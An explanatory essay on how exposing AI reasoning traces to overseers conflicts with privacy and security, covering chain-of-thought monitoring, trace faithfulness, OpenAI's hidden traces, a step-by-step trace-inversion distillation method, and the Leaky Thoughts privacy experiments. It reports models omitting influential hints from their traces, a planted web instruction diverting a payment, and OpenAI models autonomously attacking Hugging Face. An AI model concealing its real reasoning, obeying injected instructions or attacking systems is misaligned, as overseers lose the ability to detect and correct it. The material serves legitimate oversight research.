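# Where transparency of AI reasoning conflicts with privacy and security

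## What overseers ask to see, and whom it can expose

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Companies now run these models as assistants and agents that read email, fill in forms and spend money. Somebody has to check that they do so properly, whether the developer's own safety staff, outside auditors or regulators. These overseers usually ask for more than the finished answer, including the text a model writes while it works out a problem, the numbers it computes internally, and the results of safety tests. Transparency of AI reasoning means granting such requests. But the same material can contain personal data (information about an identified or identifiable person), a company's secrets, or knowledge that would help an attacker.

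### A restaurant booking at three depths

Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to book a table for two on Friday evening. The assistant can read her profile, which lists a peanut allergy, an antidepressant and two payment cards. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test with 20 invented users. Each user's profile had 26 fields, including age, social security number and current medication, and a model had to decide which ones to share in tasks such as booking a restaurant or a doctor's appointment.

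The assistant's short answer gives the time, confirms that the restaurant knows about the peanut allergy, and names the card used to hold the table. An overseer who reads only this answer can catch little more than a wrong date or an inappropriate mention of an antidepressant.

A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the text it writes to itself while working out an answer. Here the trace might go through the whole profile. It might note that the allergy belongs in the form's box for dietary needs, that the restaurant has no need to know about the antidepressant, and that one card expired in March, so it should use the other. These are sensible steps, but they put the antidepressant and both cards into writing. Something close to this happened in the test by Green and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1,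 a Chinese reasoning model, worked out correctly that a restaurant does not need a diner's age, but its reasoning stated that the diner was 41, and that reasoning then leaked into the answer. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) confirms that the trace can contain a sensitive conclusion even when the answer does not.

The activations underlie both texts. They are what a model computes internally while it processes a text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes them as long lists of numbers between the words that go in and those that come out. Nobody can read them unaided. In the booking example, they would encode, in some form, the profile the model has just read, and possibly an inference that neither text contains, such as a guess that the user is depressed.

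Activations can also carry information that a model learned during training. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In experiments, it recovered facts, including biographical knowledge, that the other model had learned through extra training and that did not appear in the text it was processing. Overseers want this ability because it might expose an objective that a model doesn't state, but it works just as well for extracting facts about a person.

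### Why a trace is worth reading

Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading reasoning traces, usually with another model, to detect misbehaviour. A model's monitorability is how well an overseer can predict or detect its behaviour from its trace. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which used 24 test environments, monitors that read the trace did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and outputs.

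To see why, suppose the restaurant's web page in the booking example hides an instruction telling any AI visitor to send the deposit to a different account. The payment looks like any other deposit, but the trace may contain the reason for it. Traces are often surprisingly explicit about such reasons. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

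They offer two explanations for such openness, necessity and propensity. The necessity comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. For each fragment of text, information moves upward through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a high layer can get back to a low one only if the model writes something down and reads it in again. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written trace, which serves as working memory. Propensity means that models tend to reason in writing even when they could manage without it. Booking a table for two takes little reasoning, so the openness of the booking trace depends on propensity, the weaker of the two reasons to expect it. A plan to break into a network and stay hidden would more likely need the working memory.

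Developers of reasoning models have mostly based rewards on the final answer and not on the trace, so a trace can contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. This makes the trace valuable to a monitor, and it probably also helps explain why private details appear in it.

### What a trace can leave out

A trace is faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions, added a hint about the answer to the prompt, and confirmed that the model had used it. Then they checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. They compare a model that leaves it out to a student who receives a note with the answer before an exam and writes up a solution without mentioning the note.

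Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. For a more worrying class of hints, which included a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, the figures were 41% and 19%. The unfaithful traces were on average much longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

These percentages do not transfer well to other settings. The questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a trace, and Anthropic allows that harder tasks might force models to reveal their real reasoning. The scoring is also unreliable. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study in the same line of research, overall faithfulness was 69.7% by one automatic scoring method and 82.6% by another. *Lie to Me* also found that GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its traces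 and 0.0% of its answers. The study counted acknowledgments by keyword, which is crude, but crude counting cannot easily explain such a wide gap.

A reasoning trace can omit the cause of an answer, yet still reveal far more about what produced the answer than the answer itself does. An admission of misconduct in a trace gives an overseer good reason to investigate, but the absence of one doesn't show that the model behaved well. For example, if a booking site labelled one restaurant a "preferred partner", an assistant might pick it for that reason but write three paragraphs about the reviews in its trace.

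Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for monitoring's mixed record in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. Training shapes the trace to produce an answer that earns a high reward, and monitoring works when the details the monitor needs happen to remain in the trace. When they trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, a judge model's rating of how complete and readable the traces were fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on hard science questions. This complicates Green and colleagues' suggestion of shorter reasoning as one way to expose less personal data.

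Written reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence over time. At the end of 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) at the scale then in use did not meaningfully harm monitorability. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published eleven months later, predicts that monitoring through traces will become harder as models scale. It examines how much models can do without writing anything down and how far they can control what their traces contain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make systems monitorable have weakened in its own tests. If written reasoning keeps losing value, overseers will presumably rely more on activations and internal documents,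 which expose people in other ways.

### Four parties who can be exposed

The user is the obvious one. Her antidepressant is in the trace, and anyone who reads the trace learns of it.

Inspecting a model can also expose people named in its training data. Suppose a local paper reported the restaurant owner's bankruptcy and the article went into the training set. Models can memorise passages from their training data, which means storing them in a form that someone can recover. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that models can leak what they have memorised. The owner may never have used the assistant and has no way of knowing that an inspection of it could reveal the bankruptcy.

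Transparency can also expose the developer's secrets. A rival with enough traces could use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another to copy its abilities. Deeper access is riskier. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the probabilities a model assigns to its next words can reveal its size and architecture, and that gradients (the signals that steer training) and activations might let someone reconstruct part of the model.

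Finally, transcripts can expose the public to harm from misuse. Suppose the developer tests whether a malicious restaurant page can trick the assistant into handing over card numbers, and publishes the full transcript. Readers learn that the weakness exists, and some learn the wording that worked. The harm could be much greater with tests on dangerous biology, and Charnock and colleagues list details about specific pathogens among the things a transcript could reveal.

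It helps to consider these parties separately, because a measure that protects one may do nothing for another. Deleting the woman's name from a trace, for example, leaves the trace just as useful to a rival. A developer can also cite her privacy as the reason for withholding something when its main worry is competition. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observe in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers have strong incentives to limit auditors' access unless the law requires them to grant it.

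### When a flow of information is appropriate

Whether an overseer wrongs the user by reading the booking trace depends on what privacy is. In an influential account, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which people share information, rather than to secrecy (*Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, 2004). On her account, a patient who tells her doctor about a symptom loses no privacy, but she does lose some if the doctor tells her employer.

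Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every flow by five parameters, and a description that leaves one out is ambiguous. The transmission principle, the least familiar of them, is the condition on which information passes, such as consent, confidence or a legal duty. Two flows from the same booking compare like this:

| Parameter | Allergy goes to the restaurant | Trace goes to an outside auditor |
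|---|---|---|
| Subject | the user | the user |
| Sender | her assistant | the developer |
| Recipient | the restaurant | an auditing firm |
| Information type | peanut allergy | allergy, medication, card details |
| Transmission principle | she asked for the booking, which needs it | a confidentiality agreement she has never seen |

The audit changes four of the five. For Nissenbaum that is only a warning sign, since her theory favours established norms by default but allows a new practice to be justified. The justification depends on whose interests the flow of information serves, which ethical and political values it affects, and whether it furthers the purposes of the setting. Her medical examples support both sides. Doctors may pass on patients' information to contain an epidemic, even against a patient's wishes, and an overseer could argue for reading traces on similar grounds. But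 patients who fear exposure lie to their doctors, and a user who fears that strangers read her traces may stop telling the assistant about her allergy.

The theory fits AI agents imperfectly. An agent decides what to look up as it works, so nobody knows beforehand which documents it will access, as *Privacy Conductor* points out. Nissenbaum now thinks the list may need a sixth entry for how information is used, which would matter a good deal if a developer collected traces for safety checks and then trained its next model on them. Because the theory concerns information about people, it does not settle what a developer may keep secret or which test results are too dangerous to publish.

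### Who looks, and how deep

Exposure depends on who reads a trace as much as on what it contains. When a user reads her own trace, nobody new learns about her medication, but a rival can also sign up as a user. The developer's monitor is usually another model, so no person sees the trace until the monitor flags it and an employee opens the file. An outside auditor may work for several developers and unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. A regulator can attach legal consequences to what it finds. A published trace is available to everyone and can't be taken back. Showing traces to all users also carries a less obvious risk, which Korbak and colleagues raise without taking a side. Users could report problems, but developers might then feel pressure to train traces to look harmless, which would make the traces less reliable as evidence.

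Auditors and regulators have standard terms for levels of access to an AI system, which Casper and colleagues adapted from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only query the model and study its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) and its activations, and grey-box access covers the partial views in between. Documentary access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box", covers training data, source code, records and the developer's own test results.

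Each depth of access lets an auditor answer different questions. A black-box auditor could send the assistant a thousand bookings for invented diners without exposing any real diner's data, but still couldn't rule out that a recorded antidepressant affects its choice of restaurant. Casper and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a model might pander to a user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. Access to documents lets an auditor trace a fault to its source, but it also exposes the training data, including the information of everyone in it.

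The depth of access is a poor guide to its privacy risk, however. Charnock and colleagues class the raw reasoning trace as black-box access, the shallowest kind, though it may hold the most readable personal data. Definitions of the categories also vary. Charnock and colleagues count access to a version of the model without its safety training as black-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts it as outside-the-box. The latter paper adds that outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

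Four questions therefore need an answer in any particular case:

1. What does the overseer see: an answer, a trace, activations, documents, or an edited version of one of these?
2. Who receives it, and who could receive it next?
3. Whom does it expose?
4. What does protection cost the overseer? Redaction, the removal of parts of a document or trace before someone else sees it, always takes something away. Black out the card numbers in the booking trace, and the monitor can no longer tell that the assistant charged the wrong card.

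## OpenAI's decision to hide its models' reasoning

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and chose not to show customers the model's reasoning traces. ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary of each trace instead. Developers using the API saw only the answer, although OpenAI charged them for the hidden text. Google and Anthropic have since adopted similar arrangements.

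### The reasons OpenAI gave

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's launch announcement, explains the decision in two paragraphs, mostly about monitoring. If the trace is faithful and readable, OpenAI can use it to "read the mind" of the model, for instance to look for signs that it is manipulating a user. To keep the trace useful for this, OpenAI must not train it to follow content rules or please users, because such training could teach the model to stop writing down what a monitor looks for. But a trace without that training may contain things a company would rather not show its customers, so OpenAI hides it.

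The announcement also lists user experience and competitive advantage as factors, without explaining either or ranking the three. OpenAI acknowledges that hiding the trace has disadvantages and tries to make up for some of them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

Two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company hid o1-preview's trace to protect it from "supervision pressure". A footnote calls preventing distillation a secondary reason. Outsiders can't check this ranking. OpenAI's published research on monitoring supports it, but some access rules the company has since added make sense mainly as protection against copying.

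### Whom each reason excludes

Monitoring requires somebody to read the trace, so it can't be a reason to hide the trace from everyone. The worry is that public exposure would put OpenAI under pressure to make its traces look harmless. An outside auditor who reads them under a confidentiality agreement creates much less of that pressure, and has a professional interest in traces that reflect the model's actual reasoning. The argument doesn't fully justify hiding traces from ordinary users either, since OpenAI could show them and publicly promise not to train the model to change them. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would keep that promise after a few weeks of bad headlines.

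The user-experience argument for hiding reasoning traces mostly concerns what appears on the screen by default. In *What Is Reasoning*, Ronacher (2026) regrets, as a software developer, that companies hide traces, but grants that the ones he can see, from open models, are often long and confusing, which he thinks is probably a good reason to separate them from what users normally see. It is a weak reason to refuse a developer who asks for a trace. Dangerous content is a more serious concern, because a trace might work through a hazardous procedure that the answer then omits. That justifies keeping the trace from users in general, but not from an auditor whose job is to find dangerous content.

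Protecting its competitive advantage gives OpenAI a reason to hide its models' reasoning only from rivals. But rivals can sign up as customers, so in practice the reason extends to every customer whose identity and intentions OpenAI can't establish. It doesn't extend to auditors if their contracts stop them from sharing what they learn with another developer.

So none of the three reasons requires OpenAI to hide traces from auditors, and a recent incident supports this. In July 2026 several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed out that reading the traces was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). The investigation did not require OpenAI to show its traces to every customer.

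OpenAI did not list privacy among its reasons. Hiding a user's own trace from her does little to protect her privacy, but it can protect a business that builds on the model. Suppose a restaurant chain runs a booking assistant whose standing instructions list which regulars get the window tables. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) note in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* that a trace can reveal such instructions, along with private details from the conversation. This would be a good reason to hide the trace from diners, but not from the chain, which wrote the instructions and pays for the text.

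### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

The competitive worry is about distillation, in which someone sends thousands of questions to a strong model (the teacher) and trains a weaker model (the student) to give the same replies. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is over distilling another developer's model.

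During training, the student learns to assign a higher probability to each fragment of the teacher's text, given the question and all the fragments before it. If the copier has only answers, the student has to learn

p(answer | question),

which for a hard problem means producing a polished solution with no preparation. If the copier also has the trace, the student learns

p(trace | question) × p(answer | question, trace).

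Learning to write the trace and then the answer is easier for a model than learning to give the answer directly. Each line of the trace is a small step from the lines before it, and by the end the trace usually contains the answer, which the model only has to copy. The trace also contains work that a finished solution leaves out, such as choosing a method, noticing a mistake and checking the result.

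Zhang and colleagues measured the difference using DeepSeek-R1, whose traces are open, as the teacher. One student, Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B, solved 42.1% of MATH500, a set of competition-level mathematics problems, before any extra training. Training on R1's answers raised this to 44.0%, and training on its traces and answers raised it to 59.6%. A second student, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, initially scored 28.3% on JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics. Its score fell to 21.6% after training on answers alone but rose to 43.7% after training that included the traces. On a coding test, however, Llama did worse after training on R1's traces than it had before.

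### Copying without the trace

Rivals do try to obtain hidden reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Also in February, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google documented similar attempts on its Gemini models.

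Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other metadata. It cites the episode in support of export controls on AI chips, so it has an interest in the threat appearing large. Still, its figures suggest that the copiers wanted more than reasoning traces. MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, and it targeted coding and tool use. A copier can presumably learn a good deal about those skills from what the model visibly does.

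Zhang and colleagues show that a copier may not need to coax any reasoning out of the target. Their method, trace inversion, trains a model to write the reasoning that could lead from a given question to a given answer:

1. The copier puts 10,000 public questions to an open model such as R1 and keeps its traces and answers. Another model condenses each trace into a summary that resembles the target's summaries.
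2. The copier trains an inversion model on these records, so that it learns to write a full trace from a question, a summary and an answer.
3. The copier puts a different 10,000 questions to the target, which here was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The inversion model expands each reply into a synthetic trace.
4. The student trains on the synthetic traces and the target's answers.

One of the questions asks for the number k that makes two vectors parallel. GPT-5.4 mini returned a vague plan as its summary, then a few lines of algebra ending in k = −1/3. The inversion model used these to produce a long monologue that works out what the condition means, sets up the equations, expresses doubt about the sign and looks for other solutions.

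The results for Qwen, with an inversion model that had learned from R1's traces, were as follows.

| Extra training for Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Its answers, with traces reconstructed without summaries | 71.8% | 41.6% |
| Its answers, with traces reconstructed from summaries | 76.0% | 43.7% |
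| R1's own traces and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% |

Qwen scored 76.0% on MATH500 after training on reconstructed traces and 68.4% after training on answers, but this difference overstates the method's benefit because training on answers had made Qwen worse. The gain over the untrained model is 4.8 points. The last row of the table also weakens the claim of theft, because R1's traces are free to anyone and improved Qwen's JEEBench score exactly as much as the traces reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini. Llama improved more with R1's traces on both tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, and they expect inversion to help most when the target is much stronger than any model the copier can study openly.

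They come closer to that situation in an experiment where R1 is the target and the inversion model learns from a far weaker open model. Reconstructed traces raised Qwen's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 36.3%, about half the improvement that R1's real traces gave. Without summaries, the score reached only 29.7%. In this experiment, hiding the trace removed about half the copier's benefit, and withholding the summary as well removed most of the rest. Summaries mattered much less when the inversion model had learned from R1, as the table shows, so this result may not hold for a well-equipped copier. But a summary that OpenAI offers users in place of the trace can also help a copier.

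The attack is also cheap. Collecting 10,000 replies from GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28. With 15,000 replies, Qwen's accuracy on MATH500 rose to 80.8%.

Hiding traces therefore seems to slow copying without preventing it. Losing the trace hurts an overseer more than a copier, because the overseer needs the model's real reasoning and the copier only needs plausible reasoning. Zhang and colleagues can't tell how closely their reconstructions match GPT-5.4 mini's real traces, but they don't need a close match for their purpose. An overseer does, because if a malicious web page had tricked the booking assistant into sending a deposit to the wrong account, a trace reconstructed from the confirmation message would probably describe an ordinary payment.

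### What developers show

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek let every user read the whole trace when it released R1 in January 2025. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), an essay from the US-based Social Science Research Council, describes this feature as hugely popular and as putting pressure on Western developers. In February 2025 OpenAI began to show fuller summaries in ChatGPT, but still not the trace itself. Anthropic at first showed full reasoning, and the essay, published that June, describes its policy as the most transparent for that reason.

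That openness did not last. Zhang and colleagues checked the documentation of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in December 2025 and found that the companies typically returned only a short summary of the reasoning and the final answer. Models that anyone can download, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, remain an exception because whoever runs them can read all of their output.

As of November 2026, OpenAI still does not give developers access to raw traces, according to its documentation. Developers can request a summary, but may first have to verify their organisation's identity. The API also returns an encrypted trace, which lets the model use its earlier reasoning in a later request without letting the developer read it. To guard against distillation, the API drops this reasoning if the conversation moves to another model family, a less capable model or a different organisation.

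From GPT-6.2 onwards, the API also drops the reasoning if a developer edits anything that came before it in the conversation. This rule protects OpenAI's secrets, but it can also affect honest developers, and it gives them a reason not to redact their customers' data. Suppose the booking assistant looks up a diner's profile and the developer later blacks out the card numbers in the stored result. The model then loses the reasoning that followed the lookup. Deleting the whole profile would not, by itself, have this effect.

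### Objections and replies

Simon Willison, who builds software on language models, objected on launch day in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024). He called it "a big step backwards" to run a complex prompt without being able to see how the model evaluated it, and he found it frustrating to pay for text he couldn't read. If the booking assistant charges the wrong card, for example, its developer can see the charge and the number of hidden tokens on the bill, but not where the model confused two cards.

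OpenAI replies that the answer repeats the useful ideas and the summary covers the rest, but developers can't depend on either for debugging. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complain that summaries they requested never arrived. A response on the company's behalf describes this as known and expected under certain conditions, particularly when a request gives the model tools to use. Developers most need an explanation for those requests, because the model uses the tools to take actions. A better reply to Willison is that raw traces are also unreliable, since models often leave out what influenced them, though an incomplete record would still help a developer more than none.

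Scholars of accountability care more about who can hold a developer to account than about debugging. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that outsiders cannot assess how accurately a summary reflects its trace. The essay proposes graduated access rather than asking every company to copy DeepSeek. Businesses that use models in critical applications would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get decision records they can audit.

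Copiers can pose as the people such a scheme would admit. Anthropic says the routes fraudsters exploited most were educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, so opening traces to any researcher who applies would be risky. It would be safer to start with regulators and contracted auditors, because the developer knows who they are and can hold them to terms. Regulators in Europe already have a limited role of this kind. In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. Under the EU's code of practice, developers file this information with the AI Office, the EU's regulator for general-purpose models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

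In *Suspicious Minds*, which begins with the attack on Hugging Face, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) extend the accountability argument beyond hidden traces. They argue that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. An investigator can still demand a trace that a company has hidden, but there is no trace to demand if the model never wrote its reasoning down.

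Some recent models do part of their reasoning in this way. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model would leave less of its thinking visible because of a technique called recurrent depth. The technique passes the model's internal numbers through some of the same layers several times before the model writes the next fragment, so it can work out more between one written word and the next. Pachocki responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, OpenAI's 2023 model. Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it* (2026) explains that this is somewhat reassuring because GPT-4 couldn't do much in a single step, so Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. Several of the experts in Kahn's report worried less about Astra itself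 than about the precedent, which other companies might take further. Pachocki also argued that monitoring could become harder even without such design changes. He has a point, since in *An Alien Mind* he describes models becoming much smarter without any written reasoning simply because their initial training has improved. But in November 2026 OpenAI found that some changes in architecture improve unwritten reasoning as well. In either case, the monitoring argument for hiding traces weakens as models write down less of their reasoning, because protecting a trace from outside pressure is only worthwhile if the trace contains useful information about that reasoning.

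## The Leaky Thoughts experiments on personal data in reasoning

A reasoning trace hidden from users can still contain personal data, and monitors and auditors may still read it. What they learn about a user depends on how much of her data the model writes down while reasoning. Green and colleagues set out to measure this in *Leaky Thoughts*, and later studies have tested similar questions on newer models.

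### Two tests of discretion

The main test uses 20 invented users, each with a profile of 26 fields, and eight situations. It has one prompt for every combination of user, field and situation, or 4,160 in total. Each prompt gives the model the user's complete profile, describes the situation and asks it to share one field, such as the user's age. An answer key from an earlier benchmark, AirGapAgent, shows whether each field is appropriate to share in each situation. For example, the model may share the user's age with a doctor's office but not with a restaurant.

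The utility score is the percentage of appropriate fields that the model shares when asked. The privacy score is the percentage of cases in which it leaks no inappropriate field. The two scores need to be read together, since a model that refused every request would score 100 for privacy and 0 for utility. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model prompted to reason step by step, came fairly close, scoring 99 for privacy and 26 for utility.

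GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, lists the personal data in a text, and a program compares the list with the profile to find leaks. Green and colleagues gave each model separate privacy scores for its answers and its reasoning traces.

In the second test, AgentDAM, the model controls a web browser on simulated versions of a shopping site, Reddit and GitLab (a site for software projects). It receives background material, such as a chat, and has up to ten actions to finish a task. Here utility is the share of tasks it completes, and privacy is the share in which no action reveals sensitive data. Nobody asks the model for a particular field, so it must determine what to leave out. This test is closer to real use, but a single part of it could take 18 hours on two high-end processors, so most of the paper's analysis uses the 4,160 prompts.

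The 13 models ranged from 8 billion to over 600 billion parameters (the learned numbers that define a model). They came from five families, each with an ordinary model and at least one reasoning model that developers had built from it. All 13 were open models, chosen partly because their raw traces are available.

### More useful, but not always more discreet

Reasoning models were nearly always more useful than the ordinary models in their families, but their effect on the privacy of answers was much less consistent. On the main test, the reasoning version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 85 for utility, up from 60 for the ordinary model, but its privacy score fell from 98 to 89. The largest fall in privacy was from 95 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B to 68 for s1.1, a reasoning model based on it.

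Only two of the eight reasoning models had a better privacy score than their ordinary counterparts on the main test, but seven of the eight did in the browser test. Although the differences were often just a few points, they suggest that how well a model protects private data depends a good deal on whether someone asks for it directly.

### What the traces contained

In the main test, the prompt instructed reasoning models not to leak unnecessary data in any part of their output, including the trace. It offered them placeholders, such as "age" in angle brackets instead of 41. The models hardly ever used them. DeepSeek-R1 used them most often, in 5.37% of its traces, and most of the others used them in fewer than 1%. Real data from the profile appeared in 19% of traces for s1, 78% for s1.1, and close to 50% for each of the other six models.

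The prompt's wording makes these figures slightly less damning. It told models that they "can" use placeholders, and it outright banned only data that the task did not need, so a model that wrote down a peanut allergy while booking a restaurant may have broken no rule. But the wording can't explain why models almost never used placeholders when the prompt called privacy a matter of paramount importance.

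Green and colleagues read 100 leaking traces to find out why they contained personal data. In 74.8% of the cases they labelled, the model had recalled a single field, for instance by writing that someone had asked for the user's age and that the age was 34. In 16.5% it recalled several fields, and in 6.8% it referred to the user by name. They compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, because when a question mentions the user's age, the model writes the age down before it determines whether to share it.

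Leaks in answers had more varied causes. In a separate sample of 100, the most common was a misunderstanding of the situation (39.8%), such as a model deciding that a job interviewer should know how many hours a week the user exercises. In 15.6% the model reasoned that a field was less sensitive than another, and in 10.9% it trusted whoever was asking. Better judgement about what a restaurant needs could prevent many of these leaks, but it would do little about the traces, because a model can write down the user's age and still judge correctly that the restaurant doesn't need it.

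Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, connect the failure to a more general weakness in following instructions within reasoning traces. On a standard instruction-following test unrelated to privacy, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B followed 87% of instructions in its answers but only 39% in its traces. This fits with training that rewards the answer and mostly ignores the trace. The weakness is bad for privacy but somewhat reassuring for monitoring, since a model that can't keep a person's age out of its trace when told to may also struggle to keep a bad intention out of it.

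### How the trace gets into the answer

A developer that hides its traces may still expose this data to people outside the company, because some of it spilled into answers by accident in the experiments. On average, 5.55% of answers contained reasoning, and the rate was 6.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 26.4% for s1. The researchers detected spills by searching answers for phrases that usually open a trace, such as "Okay," or "Alright,". This method is rough, and a spill doesn't always contain personal data.

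In the case of the 41-year-old diner, DeepSeek-R1 used the age placeholder in its reasoning trace. After refusing to share the age, it started reasoning again in the part of the output that the restaurant would see, and leaked the age there. A filter on the official trace would not have caught this.

An attacker can also extract the reasoning. Green and colleagues ended the prompt with an instruction for the model to repeat its earlier reasoning, and compared the result with a similar attempt to extract the prompt itself. In 24.7% of cases on average, the extracted reasoning contained at least one private field that the extracted prompt did not. The figure for s1.1 was 49.5%.

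### Why longer thinking protects the answer but not the trace

One experiment controlled the length of reasoning in three models, using three of the 20 profiles. If a model ended its reasoning too early, a program removed the end-of-reasoning marker and inserted a phrase such as "But, wait," so that the model carried on. Once the trace reached its limit, the program added a sentence declaring the thinking finished, and the model wrote its answer.

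When Green and colleagues raised the reasoning limit from 175 to 1,050 tokens (the pieces of text a model generates), the privacy score of the answers rose by 9.85 points on average. The share of reasoning traces that used at least one private field also rose, by 12.35 points.

Both effects can arise when the model reconsiders a decision. Suppose the restaurant's booking form asks for the diner's age. In a short trace, the model might give her age as 41, judge the question harmless and stop, and the assistant would fill in the box. If the model has to continue, it may consider why a restaurant would want this and decide to leave the box empty. Reconsidering can correct the answer because the answer depends on the model's final decision. But each new round of reasoning is also another chance to mention her age, or to bring up her medication for comparison, and anything the model mentions stays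 in the trace even if it later changes its decision.

Part of the gain in privacy came from sharing less data overall. Two of the three models also shared less of the data they should have shared, and their utility fell by 7.8 and 3.5 points. An assistant that behaves this way might withhold the peanut allergy as well as the age. The inserted phrases may have contributed, because "But, wait," prompts the model to reconsider what it has just decided. A model that thinks for longer on its own might not become more careful in the same way.

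There is better evidence that longer reasoning puts more private data in the trace. In the browser test, where nobody forced the models to keep reasoning, reasoning models wrote traces up to six times as long as those of ordinary models prompted to reason, and the longer traces contained more private data. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) also found that written reasoning increased leakage compared with ordinary prompting, though the size of the increase depended heavily on the model and the length of its reasoning.

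### RANA, and what redaction costs the model

If models won't use placeholders, software can insert them. Green and colleagues call their method RANA, for Reason, Anonymise, Answer. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons as usual until it writes its end-of-reasoning marker, and the program stops it there.
2. A detector built on GPT-4o-mini searches the trace for personal data.
3. The program replaces each item it finds with a placeholder for that type of data, so that "John Doe" becomes "name" in angle brackets.
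4. The model reads the edited trace as if it were its own and writes the answer.

On average, RANA raised the privacy score of answers by 3.13 points and lowered utility by 8.13 points. The results differed greatly between models.

| Model | Utility, without → with RANA | Privacy of the answer, without → with RANA |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 85 → 72 | 72 → 78 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 85 → 70 | 89 → 92 |
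| R1-Qwen-14B | 82 → 67 | 88 → 92 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 76 → 64 | 92 → 94 |
| QwQ-32B | 80 → 78 | 87 → 87 |
| s1-32B | 77 → 67 | 86 → 86 |
| s1.1-32B | 86 → 83 | 68 → 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61 → 66 | 95 → 95 |

The best result was for s1.1, which gained ten points of privacy and lost three of utility. QwQ, s1 and DeepSeek-R1 gained no privacy. A further experiment explains the results for QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers wrote "Female" in a user's profile, changed it to "Woman" in the finished trace, and checked which word the model used in its answer. They did the same with two phone number formats. Most models used the profile's version more often, and this tendency was strongest in QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. RANA edits only the trace, so a model that takes its facts from the profile can still leak them. For the other models, the researchers think the placeholders act as a hint to be careful, which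 would explain why these models also withhold data they should share.

The 3.13 points measure only how much the answers improved. The benefit is much larger in the trace, where RANA replaces all the personal data that its detector finds with placeholders. A monitor can still use the redacted trace to check whether the assistant gave a restaurant the diner's age, because it needs to know only that the item was an age, not the number itself.

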